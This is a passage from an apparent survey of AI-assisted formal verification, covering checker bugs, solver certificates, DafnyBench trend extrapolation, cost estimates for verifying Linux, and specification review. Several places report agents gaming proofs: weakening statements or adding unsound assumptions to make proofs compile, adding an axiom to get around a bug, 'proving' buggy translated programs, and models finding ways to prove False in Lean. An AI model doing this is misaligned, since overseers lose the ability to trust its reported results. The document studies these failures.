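A fault outside the kernel can also make a false proof look valid. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof of the theorem that Lean appeared to accept. The proof exploited a fault in a function that extracts part of a text. Trail of Bits found the fault while experimenting with code review using GPT-5.6. The library that Lean used for arithmetic on large numbers also had bugs that could lead to wrong results, so Lean's developers now require a newer version.

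The three ways to prove False in Lean that OpenAI's models found need deliberately constructed input (Lean, 2026). They matter for proofs from untrusted sources, not for people who only check their own code. AI agents arguably count as untrusted sources, because a model trained to get proofs accepted could learn to exploit such bugs. Lean's developers have also made the kernel check more of the definitions it generates itself.

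### Checking the solver's answers

Dafny and Verus give the solver Z3 a formula that describes how a program could violate its specification. If Z3 finds values that satisfy the formula, anyone can check them. If it reports that no such values exist, the verifier normally accepts this without further evidence. A bug in Z3 could therefore let a faulty program pass.

A solver can justify its answer with a certificate, a list of reasoning steps that another program can check. Take these four conditions on two statements, x and y:

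1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No combination of true and false satisfies all four. A certificate needs only two more steps:

5. x must be true, because of conditions 1 and 2. If x were false, condition 1 would require y to be true and condition 2 would require it to be false.
6. The conditions contradict one another, because of 3, 4 and 5. Since x is true, condition 3 requires y to be true and condition 4 requires it to be false.

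Each step in the proof lists the conditions it uses, so the checker does not have to search for a proof. This makes the checker small enough to verify.

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp's agents modified Z3 to produce certificates and wrote two checkers for them. One comes from an Isabelle theory with a proof that the checker accepts only valid certificates. The other is a faster Rust program, which the agents verified with Verus. Since Verus relies on Z3, the system also checks certificates for the answers Z3 returned while Verus was verifying the new checkers.

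The system certified all 3,726 formulas from 20 Rust projects. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of the certificates, and a separate verified method handled the other 16, which involved operations on individual bits. Checking the formulas took about 22 minutes on a laptop, compared with 23 minutes for Verus's own work, so it roughly doubled the running time. All 20 projects came from Philipp or the agents, so the success rate may be lower on other people's code.

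Philipp also reports errors in existing tools. Four solvers, including Z3, sometimes reported that a formula was unsatisfiable when it was not. A fifth produced valid proofs, but for a different problem from the one it was given. Three certificate checkers had errors too, so a certificate is of limited value if nobody has verified the program that checks it.

The trusted base is now smaller, but it still includes the specifications, Isabelle's kernel, the Rust compiler and the first stages of Verus's translation from Rust into formulas. Anthropic's researchers used informal correctness proofs to find several dozen type-safety issues in the Rust compiler. In one case, the compiler accepted a program that used memory after releasing it, even though all the code was of a kind Rust considers safe. The researchers used the same method to find more than 100 bugs in a Linux tool that decides whether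 programs are safe to run inside the Linux kernel.

### Bugs that tests find after verification

Will Wilson, the head of the software-testing company Antithesis, argues that a proof cannot protect a program from hardware failures or user mistakes. Inc. Russia reports that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, but that its own tests then found more defects in the verified code. Antithesis sells an alternative to verification. Its product runs an application in a controlled environment, explores many possible sequences of events and can replay those that lead to a failure, according to Signals and Threads' *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026).

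*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes the memory error that tests exposed in Lean's runtime while running a verified version of zlib. In the Ada/SPARK project, the verifier missed defects that developers found by other means. Philipp mentions human review of specifications, tests with known correct answers, and tests of communication with other implementations. For instance, a proof that encryption code never writes outside its memory does not rule out a wrong constant, but encrypting a message whose correct result is public would probably reveal the mistake.

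Proofs can also find bugs that tests miss. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* examines real bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on problems in open-source projects. In the cases it presents, a formal specification could distinguish the faulty code from the repaired version, but the project's tests could not. The paper also reports that some programs pass their tests but the prover reaches no verdict within its budget. Tests at least provide some evidence about these programs.

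Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a blockchain, a shared record of transactions. The network accepts transactions before executing them and charges each sender a fee. The team proved in Rocq that the sender of any accepted transaction can still pay the fee when the network executes it. If this were false, the network could stop processing transactions.

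The proof took four person-weeks of manual work in July 2025. A year later, Category Labs thought agents could do more than 95% of it and cut the time to under a week. However, the proof is about a formal model of the blockchain, so it protects the real network only if the code behaves like the model.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, considers formal verification an important defence against cyberattacks but not a solution to every problem, according to Inc. Russia.

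## How far the record can be extrapolated

DafnyBench is the closest thing to a repeated measurement of how well AI verifies software. Between June 2024 and September 2025, the best result on it rose from 67.8% to 96%, or to 89.2% if only single models count. Any projection of this rise depends heavily on which curve is chosen and which results are compared.

### Why a straight line fails near 100%

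The best single model gained 21.4 percentage points in 15 months, or about 1.4 points a month. At that rate it would pass 100% in spring 2026 and reach 102% in June, so the gains must slow. Points also get harder to gain as the score rises, because each one is a larger share of the problems the model still fails. A model that moves from 50% to 51% solves one in fifty of the problems it used to fail, while a model that moves from 98% to 99% solves half of them.

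Log-odds avoid this problem. If p is the pass rate, the odds of success are p / (1 − p), and

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A rising straight line on the log-odds scale approaches a pass rate of 100% without ever reaching it, because each equal step on that scale multiplies the odds by the same factor. At a pass rate of 50%, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. Multiplying the odds by nine raises the pass rate to 90%, and repeating this raises it to 98.8% and then 99.9%.

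The failure halving time is easier to interpret when scores are high. It assumes that the share of unsolved problems shrinks by the same proportion in every period. If that share is f0 at the start and f1 after t months, and h is the halving time, then f1 = f0 · 2^(−t/h), which gives

h = t · ln 2 / ln(f0 / f1).

The two methods give almost the same curve near 100% but differ at low scores. When a model improves from 1% to 10%, its odds of success rise elevenfold, but its failure rate falls only from 99% to 90%, about a seventh of a halving. Measuring progress by halving time would therefore make the early progress in Lean look negligible.

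Easy problems do not affect the halving time. Dafny verifies about 27% of the DafnyBench programs without any annotations, and leaving these out would raise both failure rates by the same factor, so f0 / f1 would stay the same. However, unsolvable problems affect the halving time because the failure rate can never fall below the share of problems that are unsolvable. They would distort a trend for CLEVER, where about half the specifications had errors, but should matter little for DafnyBench, because Dafny verified every program in it with its original annotations.

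### The halving time for Dafny

According to the headline figures, failures fell from 32.2% to 4%. That is a factor of eight, or about three halvings in 15 months, so h is about five months. Other comparisons from the same record give quite different answers:

| Comparison | Failures | Months | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to the union of seven models | 32.2% to 4% | 15 | 5.0 months |
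| The same, with the exact figure for the union | 32.2% to 3.2% | 15 | 4.5 months |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.1 | 32.2% to 10.8% | 15 | 9.5 months |
| The same, counted from the models' release dates | 32.2% to 10.8% | 17 | 10.8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to AxDafny | 10.8% to 7.3% | 9 | 16 months |
| Claude 3 Opus to AxDafny | 32.2% to 7.3% | 24 | 11.2 months |

Pooling results across models makes the largest difference in the first 15 months. Claude 3 Opus had ten attempts at each program, while seven models with ten attempts each could have had up to 70 in total. Comparing single models with the same number of attempts nearly doubles the halving time.

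Sampling error matters less. A failure rate of 4% is about 31 programs out of 782. If the benchmark is a random sample of similar programs, the 95% confidence interval for that count is about 20 to 42, which puts h between 4.2 and 5.8 months. Including the margin of ±1.7 points that Loughridge and colleagues give for Claude 3 Opus widens the range only slightly. The same calculation for the single models gives 7.9 to 11.4 months, so sampling error does not explain the gap between five months and nine and a half.

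The halving time is also proportional to the interval used, which is debatable. Bursuc and colleagues describe the rise in their abstract as progress "over the past year", which would give a halving time of four months for the headline figures. But the models came out 17 months apart, in March 2024 and August 2025, which would give a halving time of nearly six months.

The number of attempts can even make the trend disappear, because first-attempt scores hardly changed between 2024 and 2026.

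Contamination, which nobody has measured on DafnyBench, would make the true halving time longer. If five of Claude Opus 4.1's 89.2 points came from contamination, for example, the halving time for single models would be 14.6 months instead of 9.5.

### What a third result adds

Two results cannot show which curve is right. A straight line, a log-odds line and a constant halving time each have two adjustable numbers, so each passes exactly through any two points. They differ only in what they predict next. AxDafny's result from about nine months later provides a rough test:

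| Curve through the single-model results of 2024 and 2025 | Prediction for June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line in percentages | 102.0% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 94.9% |
| Constant halving time of 9.5 months | 94.4% |
| AxDafny's actual result | 92.7% |

The result rules out the straight line but does not distinguish between the other two curves, whose predictions differ by only about four programs. Both predicted too few failures, even though AxDafny allowed twice as many attempts as the earlier tests, so progress may have slowed. However, a constant halving time predicted 44 failures and AxDafny had 57, a difference that chance could just about produce. The remaining programs may also be unusually hard, and stronger models than those in the AxDafny study may already have been able to verify more of them. Testing the curve properly would require running several generations of models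 with the same prompts, number of attempts and budget.

Even a precise halving time would soon stop being informative. Starting from AxDafny's 57 failures, halving every five months would leave about 5 programs unsolved at the end of 2027 (a 99.4% pass rate), and halving every 16 months would leave about 26 (96.7%). Neither rate would be much evidence of whether AI could verify a web browser.

### Human time, cost and size of proof

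Unlike a benchmark score, which cannot exceed 100%, the human time a task takes has no upper limit. In the blog post *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) calculates that the first seL4 proof took half a person-day for every line of the kernel. A comparable figure for AI would be the longest verification job, measured in expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Nobody can calculate this from the results of DafnyBench or the vericoding benchmark, because neither records how long an expert would take on each problem.

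METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this kind of measure for general software and research tasks. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected recent values down by up to 20%.

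METR's time horizon can also be measured only up to a limit, because METR needs tasks long enough for the best models to fail. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. This resembles the saturation of DafnyBench, except that a pass rate stops rising at 100%, while the time horizon becomes a lower bound.

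METR's horizons are also a poor guide to verification projects. The first seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or roughly 40,000 working hours. That is about 2,500 times as long as 16 hours. The difference is a little over 11 doublings, which would take almost three more years at 89 days per doubling. Yet agents verified the compiled xv6 kernel within 102 days in 2026, and other agents took 11 days to finish a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that mathematicians had expected to take years. A proof project splits into lemmas that a checker accepts or rejects one at a time, so many agents can combine short pieces of reliable work into a long proof. People also steered the xv6 agents with thousands of prompts, and a measure of unaided work would not include that help.

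Cost per verified property is more useful to a company deciding whether to verify its software. The results from *Vero* allow a rough calculation. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting cost $2,865 and proved about 2,360 specifications when it also wrote the code, or about $1.21 for each. It completed 27 projects, at an average of $106. The run at the medium setting cost only $928 but completed just two projects, at an average of $464.

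The cost per property is hard to compare over time because properties vary in scope. Some of Vero's specifications describe a single function call, while others need an invariant of the whole system. An author could also lower the average by splitting an easy requirement into ten small ones. A fair comparison would use the same specifications at each date and include the cost of failed attempts and human supervision.

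Some individual projects record the costs and errors of their work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) is one such record, by a formal-methods specialist who worked with a group of AI agents. The author concludes that machine verification at AI speed is economical and even essential to productivity, because it makes large amounts of AI-written work usable. The paper does not claim that this arrangement is typical or would suit other researchers, and few developers have the author's background.

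Lines of proof are easy to count but are the least informative measure. The first seL4 proof had about 200,000 lines. The proofs that Anthropic and Theorem published in 2026 had 180 million, about 900 times as many, but gave a much weaker guarantee.

Better solvers also lower the count, while better language models usually raise it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* gives a ratio of proof to code of 3:1 to 10:1 for many published projects, but an undemanding specification lowers this ratio, a weakness already seen with seL4 and Ironclad.

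Proof length can help estimate how much larger a statement the same budget could cover as costs fall. In the large Isabelle projects that Matichuk and colleagues studied, proof length grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement. If that also held for AI-written proofs and the cost per line halved every year, the size of statement a fixed budget could cover would double only every two years. Nobody has tested whether the relationship holds for AI-written proofs, which may be longer for the same statement.

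### What could sustain the trend

The first reason to expect further progress is that a proof checker can be used to train models as well as test them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. For most kinds of writing, someone has to judge whether an attempt succeeded, but a proof checker does this automatically for proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a language model making such attempts as a tireless but fallible generator of candidates.

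Training needs problems as well as a checker, and people have written few verified programs. Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Disco*, point out that GitHub has millions of Python repositories, while DafnyBench, the largest public collection of Dafny programs, has fewer than 800 files. They built a system in which language models write new verified programs, specifications and proofs included. Its agents have three roles:

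- Initiators read a random README file (the introduction to a software project) and a piece of the language's documentation, and write a small program on a related theme.
- Fixers receive programs that the compiler or verifier has rejected and try to repair them.
- Extenders make working programs longer and more complex.

The README files are there to provide variety. Without them, the models' ideas for programs became too similar. To measure variety, Poesia and colleagues choose a feature of the programs, such as how deeply their loops are nested, and calculate its entropy:

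H = −Σ P(v) · log P(v)

where P(v) is the share of programs in which the feature has the value v. Suppose a collection has four programs. If none has a loop, the entropy is 0. If the nesting depths are 0, 0, 1 and 2, it is 1.5 with logarithms to base 2, and if all four depths differ it reaches its maximum of 2. A million copies of one program would still have an entropy of 0, so the measure does not reward size alone. The system trains its models to write programs that raise the entropy as well as pass the verifier.

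Poesia and colleagues produced more than 100,000 verified programs in Dafny, Verus and Frama-C, a verifier for C, and trained the open model Qwen 2.5-Coder 32B on them. On programs written by people, the trained model was substantially better than the original at adding annotations and proving lemmas, and on some tasks it was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5.

This is good evidence that synthetic programs can help a weaker model catch up. It is less clear whether they would improve the strongest models, because the training began with examples from a stronger model. Entropy also measures how varied the specifications are, not whether anyone would want them, so a thousand different specifications that all require too little of the program would score well.

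Catching up is still useful because it makes verification cheaper. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Goedel-Code-Prover* beat provers many times its size, and Kimi K2.6 proved short Iris lemmas as reliably as Claude Opus 4.7, though much more slowly. If small models can prove the routine lemmas, a project can spend its budget for larger models on the difficult ones.

Reusable libraries and processor models could lower costs even if language models stopped improving. The saving depends on whether later projects can find and use the lemmas, which is less certain when an agent has written millions of lines for a single proof.

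### What could slow it

Part of the recent progress came from larger budgets, which cannot keep growing at the same rate. When Logical Intelligence raised Aleph's limit on PutnamBench from $100 to $300 per problem, the failure rate fell by more than three-quarters. The two runs were so close together that plotting the results by date would show extremely fast improvement. This part of the trend will end if companies stop raising their limits, although lower prices for the same work would have a similar effect to larger budgets.

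Checking takes computing time too. Running tools took about a fifth of Claude Code's time on CLEVER, so even an infinitely fast model would have finished at most about five times as fast, unless it needed fewer checks or the checker also became faster. That share could be much higher for machine-code proofs with millions of lines. Training on checker feedback multiplies the number of checks, because every attempt needs one. Bursuc and colleagues cite the AI company Harmonic, which used half a million processors to run Lean for its work on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

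Saturation interrupts the measurements more than the progress itself. When a benchmark becomes too easy, researchers replace it with a harder one, and scores start again from a lower level. AxDafny verified 92.7% of DafnyBench but only 56.4% of the new competition problems. Plotting the two results as one series would look like a collapse, while the DafnyBench score alone would make verification look nearly solved. The new benchmarks have too few results so far to show a trend of their own.

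Writing specifications is likely to be the most persistent limit, since nearly all the trends above measure how well models prove statements that someone else wrote. Loughridge and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their benchmark did not test whether a model could turn a request in ordinary language into a formal specification, and said that this was hard to evaluate. Fewer failed proofs therefore do not imply that models have improved equally at deciding what to prove.

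Training on checker feedback may even lead to worse specifications. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) describes case studies in which agents formalised correctness proofs for scientific software. The agents tended to weaken what they had to prove, or add unsound assumptions, if this made the proof compile. People had to check the formal statements and definitions by hand, and more complex proofs needed more help from experts. But once the experts had made the connections between the parts explicit, the agents could do much of the remaining work.

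Proofs about compiled programs also depend on a model of the machine, and a checker cannot confirm that this model is correct either. According to *ProofStudio* (2026), Anthropic's report names the adequacy of specifications and machine models as limits of its guarantees. Assessing either requires scarce expertise. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write large proofs by hand. AI can do much of their proof writing, but they are probably among the few who can judge whether a specification is good enough.

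Metz adds that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it for mathematics, because software is messier and its rules are less settled. The 2026 results suggest that this hinders specifying and modelling software more than proving a given statement. EasyProver resolved nearly all the verification conditions that the 2025 provers could not resolve.

### Forecasts on record

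Loughridge and colleagues expected in 2024 that AI would soon make formal verification much easier. They also hoped that AI would one day automate it completely, which they thought would bring its cost close to zero and dramatically increase adoption. AI has since made verification much easier, and costs have fallen sharply for small programs, but the xv6 project still needed 2,153 hours of Claude's running time and constant human direction.

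Bursuc and colleagues made a narrower forecast in September 2025. The models they tested had solved only 7.6% of the Lean tasks that used the new `mvcgen` feature, and they expected a significant improvement within two years as models were trained on the feature and Lean's automation improved. Lean results overall have since improved far more than that forecast required, but mainly because of the move to agents that run Lean in a loop.

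The sceptical forecast in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, made in April 2025, has held up less well. It was that anyone was unlikely to verify a system truly like seL4 at much lower cost any time soon. About a year and a half later, the xv6 team had verified a compiled kernel in 102 days, compared with about four years for the first seL4 proof. One could reasonably object that xv6 is a teaching system and that its specification may demand less, but the remaining gap is much smaller than it was in 2025.

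In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, which is the best-known kind of optimistic forecast. He argued that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving that there are none, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. If AI makes proofs much cheaper, verification becomes worthwhile for more systems. He could imagine proof writing becoming fully automatic "in the next few years", after which the main technical difficulty would be writing specifications. He suspected that the limiting factor would soon be culture, because engineers would have to realise that the methods had become practical.

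A year later, the technical part of this forecast is closer to coming true than the part about adoption. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* reports that models crossed a threshold in formal proof in late 2025, about when Kleppmann was writing. It also describes formalising results in Lean or Rocq as increasingly routine among researchers in formal methods and programming languages, but they were the people most likely to adopt it first.

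Industry is more cautious. The software consultancy Thoughtworks agrees with Kleppmann that coding agents have lowered the cost of formal verification, but its guide *Formal verification* still describes the method as expensive for large systems and suggests using it selectively on critical components. The company's Technology Radar, a regular review of software tools, lists the specification language TLA+ under "Assess", which means that companies should explore it, a step below trying it in a real project. TLA+ usually checks the design of a system, so even wide adoption would not mean that companies were proving their code correct.

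Kleppmann now seems to have been too confident in two of his supporting claims. He wrote that it was virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, but people using AI found several ways to do so in Lean in the summer of 2026. He also thought the risk of errors in translating specifications between ordinary and formal language was manageable. It may be, but the agents tend to weaken statements, so someone has to guard against such errors.

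RAND, an American research institute, surveyed formal-methods experts for its 2026 report RRA4881-1. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes the question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. This is narrower than whether most software will be verified, but still demanding, because AI infrastructure runs enormous numbers of computations at the same time. The proofs of autumn 2026 mostly do not cover software like this. The models from Anthropic and Theorem and from Zellic cover only single-threaded programs, and the xv6 proof covers concurrency, but only in a small kernel.

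The most concrete forecasts come from Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, who in June 2026 made predictions about what would be verified by the end of 2027. They cover the C compilers clang and gcc, the absence of memory errors in Linux, and a whole chip, with a caveat about specifications. A year remains, and existing results are closer to some of these three goals than to others.

- For compilers, the desired theorem is well known, since CompCert has had one for years and agents have moved its proof to Lean. But clang and gcc each have millions of lines of code, accept many extensions to C and optimise programs far more aggressively. Someone would have to define what those extensions mean before an agent could prove that the compilers translate them correctly.
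- For Linux, the specification is comparatively easy, because a memory error means much the same in every C program. Anthropic and Theorem used a similarly general property for 123 libraries. The difficulty is in the proof, since Linux has tens of millions of lines of code and many parts of it run at once. It needs invariants that hold across the whole kernel, the kind of statement that agents most often failed to prove in *Vero*.
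- For a chip, an exact description of the instructions can serve as much of the specification, and teams have already written such descriptions for RISC-V, Arm and x86. In the proofs about compiled programs, however, the processor is an assumption. A proof about the chip would have to show that the circuits really behave as the description requires.

A halving time from DafnyBench cannot settle any of these predictions, because it measures only how quickly models learned to annotate programs that averaged about 1,900 characters and already had specifications.

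## What a wholesale shift to verified software would require

"Verified" can mean that developers have proved a program never reads outside its memory, or that they have proved every output is correct. The work needed to move most software to verified code depends heavily on which guarantee people want.

### Four grades of guarantee

For a program that unpacks compressed archives, the main grades are:

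- No memory errors. The program never reads or writes outside the memory it may use, whatever file it receives.
- No crashes. It also never stops unexpectedly. A program without memory errors can still do this, for instance by dividing by zero.
- Selected security properties. It also obeys particular rules that its developers chose, such as never writing a file outside the folder the user picked.
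- Full functional correctness. Unpacking an archive always returns exactly the files that went into it.

Each grade usually builds on the ones above it in the list, because a memory error can break any other rule.

Even a proof of full functional correctness does not cover every security property. Apple proved that its implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two quantum-secure algorithms for encryption and signatures, compute what the US standards prescribe. It relied on conventional testing, including simulation, to check that they do not leak secrets.

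The table gives a rough judgement of the grade that each kind of software could reach first.

| Software | First plausible grade | Source of the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic libraries | Full functional correctness | Published standards |
| Compilers | Full functional correctness | Definitions of the source and machine languages |
| Small kernels | Security properties, such as isolation between programs | The kernel's documentation and the processor's definition |
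| Payment systems and blockchains | Security properties | Rules about money, for example that a sender can pay the fee |
| Parsers and decoders in C | No crashes | Existing fuzz tests |
| Linux and other large kernels | No memory errors | One general rule for all the code |
| Ordinary apps and websites | No memory errors | The rules of the programming language |

The order in which software gets verified depends more on how easy its specification is to write than on how critical the software is. A cryptographic standard describes every step of an algorithm, while nobody has a complete description of what a typical website should do.

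For ordinary apps, most of the work of preventing memory errors is already done. Languages such as Java and Python prevent nearly all of these errors if the runtime system has no bugs. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause them, except in sections marked `unsafe`. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes a method that translates Rust into Lean and relies on these compiler checks instead of proving memory safety itself, so its proofs can focus on higher grades.

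### An estimate for Linux

cJSON, a small C library that reads and writes JSON data, has roughly 1,600 lines of proof for each line of code. At that ratio, a proof of Linux would have 48 billion lines, assuming Linux has 30 million lines of code. That is about 270 times as many lines of proof as Anthropic and Theorem published for 123 libraries.

The proof of the compiled xv6 kernel gives lower ratios of proof to code. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports that the kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and that agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof, of which about 725,000 are specifically about the kernel. Handwritten proofs were much shorter relative to the code. For the compiler CompCert, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives eight lines of proof per line of code, and Leroy's original figures give five to six.

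Claude was active for 2,153 hours on xv6, so it produced about 590 lines an hour. In the CLEVER tests, Claude Code cost about $11 for a full hour, which would make each line cost about two cents. Checking the complete xv6 proof takes 81 minutes on a machine with 24 processor cores. Scaling these figures up gives the following estimates for Linux:

| Lines of proof per line of code | Total lines | Model cost | Checking time on one such machine |
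|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600, as for cJSON | 48 billion | $900 million | 6 years |
| 190, everything the agents wrote for xv6 | 5.7 billion | $110 million | 8 months |
| 109, only the parts about the xv6 kernel | 3.3 billion | $60 million | 5 months |

The estimate of model costs is probably too low, because some of the xv6 records are missing and several agents may have run during the same hour. Checking time is less of a problem than it looks, because the xv6 proofs are in separate files for each function and many machines can check them at once. A thousand machines might check even 48 billion lines in a few days. However, listing the axioms behind the final theorem took 17 of the 81 minutes, and that step may be harder to divide among machines.

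None of these figures is a forecast, because proof length does not simply grow in proportion to code. Part of the work happens only once. If F is the length of the reusable part, v the length of proof per line of code and n the number of lines of code, then

total = F + v · n.

For xv6, F is about 265,000 lines, including rules for each processor instruction, models of devices and the logic for reasoning about concurrent hardware. This adds about 40 lines of proof per line of code when spread over 6,657 lines of code, but would add almost nothing over 30 million. A proof-to-code ratio from a small library can therefore be far too high for a large system if the ratio counts such reusable material.

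On the other hand, v would probably rise, because a proof about one part of Linux has to consider what the parts running alongside it may do. The kernel also supports many more devices and kinds of file system than xv6. Linux is about 4,500 times as large as xv6, so if effort grew with the square of a system's size, as *Benchmarking Crimes* suggests, Linux would need about 20 million times the effort. At $11 an hour, model use for xv6 would have cost about $24,000, so the bill for Linux would be about $480 billion. Dividing the kernel into modules with clear boundaries would avoid much of this cost, but Linux's developers did not design it to be divided that way.

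People's time may be a tighter limit than the cost of using AI models. The xv6 project took 102 days and more than 6,000 prompts. At the same rate, a similar team would need about 1,260 years to verify Linux. Finishing in one year would take 1,260 such teams, and few people today could lead one.

### People who can state and review specifications

The final theorem about xv6 describes what appears on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the only permitted output is `hello world` or one of a few specified errors. To know exactly what the theorem means, a reader must understand about 4,600 lines of definitions and a 21,000-line description of the RISC-V processor. This is less than 2% of the development, but it is still a lot of difficult material.

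The team did not need to review the specifications of individual kernel functions as carefully. These total about 85,000 lines, but they are only intermediate steps towards the final theorem, and Rocq rejects the final proof if two of them do not fit together. The amount of careful review therefore depends much more on what the system promises its users than on how many functions it contains.

Someone still has to read the final theorem statements closely. Towards the end of the project, the xv6 team asked an agent to archive the notes on completed work, and the agent replied that one part was unfinished. The theorem that files survive a power failure assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about a disk after a failure. An agent had recorded this in the notes, but they contained so many minor details that the researchers had not read them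 all.

The agents were also poor at choosing suitable concepts. Their first specifications for the file system described the raw contents of disk blocks, which made the proofs too complicated to finish. The researchers made them use abstract files and directories instead, and they could then complete the proofs. In another case, an agent changed the kernel code and added an axiom to get around a bug it had not recognised.

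Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), in *Skills for the future software profession*, summarise two round tables, each with 30 to 40 researchers and practitioners. They conclude that future engineers will not need to be experts in formal methods, but must be able to judge whether a specification captures what users want. They also warn that developers who rely on agents may gradually forget why their software works as it does. A specification could preserve some of that knowledge if developers update it with the code.

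The participants had come to discuss trustworthy AI for code, so their agreement is weak evidence about the wider industry. But companies that sell verification have reached a similar view. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a report by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Claude Opus 5.5 formalised a software toolkit's code, mostly in Lean, and Cherny got 16 proposed bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a real success at finding bugs, but one that does not show whether the toolkit is correct. To establish that, people would have to examine the formal model of the code and the properties the agent chose.

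### Models of hardware, operating systems and networks

A program's specification also has to describe the environment the program runs in. For xv6, the researchers started with the processor description from RISC-V International, the organisation behind the standard, and added models of shared memory, power failures and a few devices. They tested the combined model by running short programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. For each outcome they observed, they proved in Rocq that the model could produce it.

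This work exposed errors in both the official processor description and the kernel. In the processor description, one core could accidentally restore memory access that another core had just withdrawn. The kernel relied on a setting that the emulator switches on by default but the RISC-V specification leaves off. The kernel's developers had tested it only on that emulator, so the mistake had never shown up.

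The device models cover serial ports, a disk controller and an interrupt controller in about 4,500 lines. An ordinary laptop also has graphics, wireless and many other devices, and manufacturers often publish no exact description of them. Lahiri (2026) notes in *Neuro-Formal Verification* that the developers of SLAM/SDV, a tool for verifying device drivers, spent decades building and maintaining models of the operating system.

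Networks are also hard to model, because a program has no control over the computers at the other end. A realistic model has to assume that messages may arrive late, twice or not at all, and that an attacker may forge them.

Some of these models can come from earlier proofs. Once a kernel is verified, the specifications of its services can serve as the model of the operating system in proofs about other programs. The xv6 team verified the shell and several small commands this way. Companies that used the same kernel and processor could therefore share much of this work.

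### Mainstream programming languages

Most developers use languages that verification tools do not support. Lean's developers and others have built tools for Rust, and teams can prove properties of any compiled program by working from its machine code. But Python programs usually run inside another program, the interpreter, so a proof about machine code would have to cover the interpreter too.

In August 2026, Lahiri proposed a way to use existing verifiers for any language, called neuro-formal verification. An AI agent translates the program, the property and the relevant library documentation into a language such as Dafny, and another step searches for a proof there. One of the examples is a Python function that adds 1 to each number in a list and returns the average:

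```
def shifted_mean(l):
    return sum(x + 1 for x in l) / len(l)
```

The property is that the result equals the ordinary average plus 1. The agent turns Python's description of `sum` into a Dafny definition and adds the precondition that the list is not empty. The proof needs a lemma that adding 1 to each of n numbers increases their sum by n.

If the programmer had added 1 only once, to the total, Dafny would fail to prove the property. A failed proof is not enough to establish a bug, so the method looks for an input that makes the property false and has Dafny prove that it does. For the list [0, 0], the faulty function returns 1/2 instead of 1, which a developer can confirm by running the original Python.

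The method gives up the guarantee that the Dafny program means the same as the Python one. An agent that is given the proof goal can translate a faulty program into a correct one, and the proof will succeed. To reduce this risk, Lahiri divides the work into stages and hides the goal from the stages that translate. This makes a large difference. Without separate stages, an agent "proved" 98% of the correct programs in a test and 98% of those with known bugs.

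The test used 206 Python programs with a median length of seven lines, and half of them had bugs. The staged method gave a verdict on 128 programs, and 92% of those verdicts were right. A language model that judged the programs without any proof answered every time but was right only 72% of the time. Most of the wrong verdicts came from incorrect preconditions, which were mistakes about how people were supposed to use the programs.

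The results would look different in ordinary software, where far fewer than half of all functions have bugs. The method found 46% of the faulty programs and wrongly rejected about 6 of the 103 correct ones. In a project with 1,000 functions and 10 bugs, these rates would produce about 5 real alarms and nearly 60 false ones. The method would also report about 690 functions as correct, of which fewer than one on average would contain a bug. This could help an auditor decide where to look, but it is much weaker than a proof about the program itself. Lahiri suggests that 99.99% accuracy would be extremely useful.

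### Proving old code or rewriting it

Proving existing code correct as it stands keeps its speed and the behaviour that other programs rely on. The xv6 project shows that this can work even when the developers never planned for verification. The team found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program, and otherwise made only minor changes.

Old code often behaves in ways that nobody would deliberately specify. In xv6, a request to stop process number 0 marked an unused entry in the process table, and the kernel then stopped whichever new process received that entry. This behavior broke none of the kernel's internal rules. The team could have written a specification that permitted it, but instead changed the kernel to ignore the request.

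Some changes have drawbacks. Two parts of the kernel could write to the same serial port without coordinating. This risked losing text, but it was meant to let students print debugging messages even when another part of the kernel was stuck. The team made both parts wait for the same lock, which was reasonable in a verified kernel but less convenient for students who are still introducing bugs.

A rewrite lets developers choose a design that is easier to prove correct and a language that rules out memory errors. The new program may be slower, as in several of the *Vero* and AxDafny results, or may lack a feature that nobody documented. Rewriting makes most sense when the software has a precise standard and good tests. For ML-KEM and ML-DSA, Apple considered existing verified implementations, but most did not meet its requirements. It wrote its own optimised code and then verified it.

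### Keeping proofs valid as software changes

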